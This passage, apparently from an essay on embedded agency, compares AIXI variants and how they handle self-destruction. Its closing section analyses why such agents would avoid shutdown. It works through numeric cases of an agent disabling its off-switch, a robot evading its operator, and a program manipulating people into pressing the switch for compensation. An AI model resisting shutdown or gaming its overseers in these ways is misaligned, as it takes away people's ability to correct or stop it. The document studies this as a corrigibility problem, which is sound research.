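In the example that misled joint AIXI, self-reflective AIXI gets the right answer. It conditions only on the drop, which is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the chip hypothesis stays at 99%. The agent then expects a drop to be followed by a record of blank actions and no reward, so it values the drop at 0.1 and puts the anvil down instead. It can do this even if it expects its percepts to continue forever, because it expects to stop acting on them.

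An agent that can doubt its later choices may doubt them too much. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that wants to swim from one island to another. It swims very well, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. AIXI jumps in because it plans to swim. A self-predicting agent that has never jumped may assign some probability to deliberately sinking once it is in the water, and so stay ashore and never learn that it would have swum.

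In the two-button example, pressing right was worth 1.67 to an agent that was certain to use what it learned. If the agent expects to pick the better button on each later press only with probability $s$, pressing right is worth $\tfrac23+s$, compared with 1.5 for pressing left every time, so it experiments only if $s$ is above 5/6. AIXI's assumption that its rule will stay intact is wrong near magnets and anvils, but everywhere else it lets the agent carry out multi-step plans. Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is inherent.

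Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. First, the agent's own policy must be among the candidates in $\zeta$, which Wyeth and colleagues achieve with reflective oracles. Second, the agent must not too badly misjudge situations that it would not get itself into. Wyeth objects that the second assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, since it requires the agent to know how something will turn out without having tried it. Wyeth tried instead to prove that an agent that trusts itself enough will act almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken because the agent may undervalue courses of action it does not expect to follow.

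### An agent that its environment computes

All these agents still exchange actions and percepts with something outside them. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, dropped the exchange altogether in 2012. Their agent is a string of bits in the environment's memory, and the environment runs it like everything else. Write $\pi_t$ for the contents of that stretch of memory at time $t$, $\rho$ for the best available model of the universe, $u$ for a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ for the discount. The value of a history is

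$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

and the optimal agent is the initial program $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest value. Nothing after $\pi_1$ involves a maximisation. As Orseau and Ring put it, the only genuine choice belongs to whoever writes the initial program, and after that the universe takes its course.

In this framework, an anvil is an event that overwrites some of the agent's bits, and the formula fully accounts for it. Suppose one program earns a utility of 1 per step and has a 5% risk of destruction in each step. A second program spends a tenth of its effort watching for falling objects, which reduces its utility to 0.9 per step and its risk to 0.5%. Without discounting, the expected total utility is 20 for the first program and 180 for the second, so the definition selects the second.

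Orseau and Ring imagine an agent made of cells in a cellular automaton, with a utility of 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Small patterns called gliders drift in from outside and can destroy the heart, which would end the utility, so the best program is the one that avoids them longest. If the utility instead counted live cells anywhere on the grid, the best program might be one that sacrificed its heart to fill the grid with live cells.

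The framework answers the anvil problem for designers rather than for the agent. The knowledge that anvils destroy servers is in $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in, but the selected program may handle the danger with a reflex and no model of itself. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

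### Universes and bridges

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) stays closer to AIXI. Its agents hold beliefs about universes, each of which includes the agent, how it learns and everything around it. The paper replaces the reflective oracle with a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants also use it.

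Unlike AIXI's prior, a simplicity prior over universes favors a universe with two similar agents over one with two unrelated agents, because the similar agents can share one description. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always links the agent's own policy to its environment, so what others do becomes evidence about what it will do. They use this mainly to explain cooperation between similar agents, but it also bears on the anvil problem. AIXI can reuse its description of a twin only to predict its own percepts, whereas an agent with beliefs about universes can reuse it to describe its whole machine. If the twin stops making choices once an anvil crushes it, then in the simplest universe the agent would stop too.

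That prediction protects the server only if the agent uses it in planning. Meulemans and colleagues combine their predictor either with optimal planning or with a method that, like Self-AIXI, improves on the agent's predicted behaviour. They also point out that today's AI agents, built on models trained to predict sequences, already predict actions and percepts together.

None of this helps unless the agent's model connects a place in the simulated world with the agent's own point of view. Bensinger calls such a connection a bridge hypothesis. It links an agent's experiences to physical events, as in "the image goes dark when the voltage on this pin drops". In *The Problem with AIXI* he applies the idea to a drug he has never taken. He can study what it does to other people's brains, use the bridges he accepts in his own case to infer what those people experience, and work out what he would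 probably experience himself.

AIXI's programs contain bridges only for percepts. The camera program and the server program had different percept bridges, but neither had a bridge from the processor to AIXI's choices. A bridge for actions, such as "I choose left when this circuit outputs 1", would add that connection. If the agent then saw an anvil fall on someone else's circuit, it could infer that its own choices depend on a circuit of the same kind.

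Bensinger adds that such an agent can have hypotheses about a world without itself, in which the laboratory continues to operate and the agent's goals succeed or fail. An agent with bridges also doesn't need a special rule to expect its experience to end when the hardware behind it breaks. This answers Bensinger's own worry that such rules make death too complicated to expect.

### The same reason to avoid anvils and off-switches

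An agent has a reason to prevent damage to itself if it knows the damage would end its influence. *The Problem with AIXI* reports Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that an AI with a reasonable view of the world and almost any goal would come to fear death for this reason. Bensinger cites the argument in favour of realistic agents, whose fear of death would rest on true beliefs rather than on tricks such as the simulated hell.

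But the argument applies to shutdown as much as to accidents. In the ten-step example, an agent earned 1 per step until someone pressed its switch after step 5. If an anvil is due to fall on its server after step 5, the agent expects a total of 5 from ignoring the anvil and 9 from spending one step moving it. Likewise, it expects 5 from ignoring the switch and 9 from spending one step disabling it.

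None of these frameworks distinguishes the two cases, because each evaluates the future by a single total, and an anvil or a press matters only through its effect on that total.

The connection is especially close for self-predicting agents. Suppose the cleaning robot works in a second building without radiation, where an operator overrides it on four visits out of ten and makes it stand still. Its record shows actions it would not have selected, followed by a loss of reward, much as it did in the radioactive rooms, so it will avoid the operator for the same reason that it avoids radiation. Orseau and Armstrong's method for Q-learning would fail here, because Self-AIXI evaluates its options by assuming that it will next take the action it predicts, rather than the best one available. In this respect it resembles empirical Sarsa, which avoided the whisky and disabled the off-switch.

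Joint AIXI and reflective AIXI plan as if they will take the best actions later. This gives them less reason to resist an override that only replaces the actions they select, and less reason to avoid a magnet. Like AIXI, they can still learn that a button press stops their rewards.

Beliefs about universes can help an agent learn sooner that it can be shut down. AIXI cannot learn from its own permanent shutdown, but an agent that applies what it learns about similar agents to itself could watch operators permanently switch off another machine and conclude that the same switch would end its own choices.

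Omohundro's argument for self-preservation is weaker when someone else could pursue the agent's goal better. Suppose an agent wants paperclips to exist, makes 1 per step, and knows that its operators will switch it off after step 5 and replace it with a machine that makes 1.5. Letting them press the switch leads to 12.5 paperclips and disabling it leads to 9, so the agent lets them press it. An agent that wants its own reward would get only 5 by doing the same, so it disables the switch.

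Orseau and Ring's utility function can refer to anything in the history of the agent's memory, so designers could use it to distinguish an authorised press of the switch from an accident. If the utility stayed at 1 in every step after an authorised press and dropped to 0 after an accident, the best program would move the anvil and leave the switch alone. But this is another form of Armstrong's compensation, and it has to be the right size. A program that earned only 0.9 per step from its work would do better by getting someone to press the switch. Designers also have to define which presses count as authorised. The same relay may cut the server's power because an operator pressed a button or because a falling wrench hit it, and an agent that understands its hardware perfectly will predict the same loss of control in either case.
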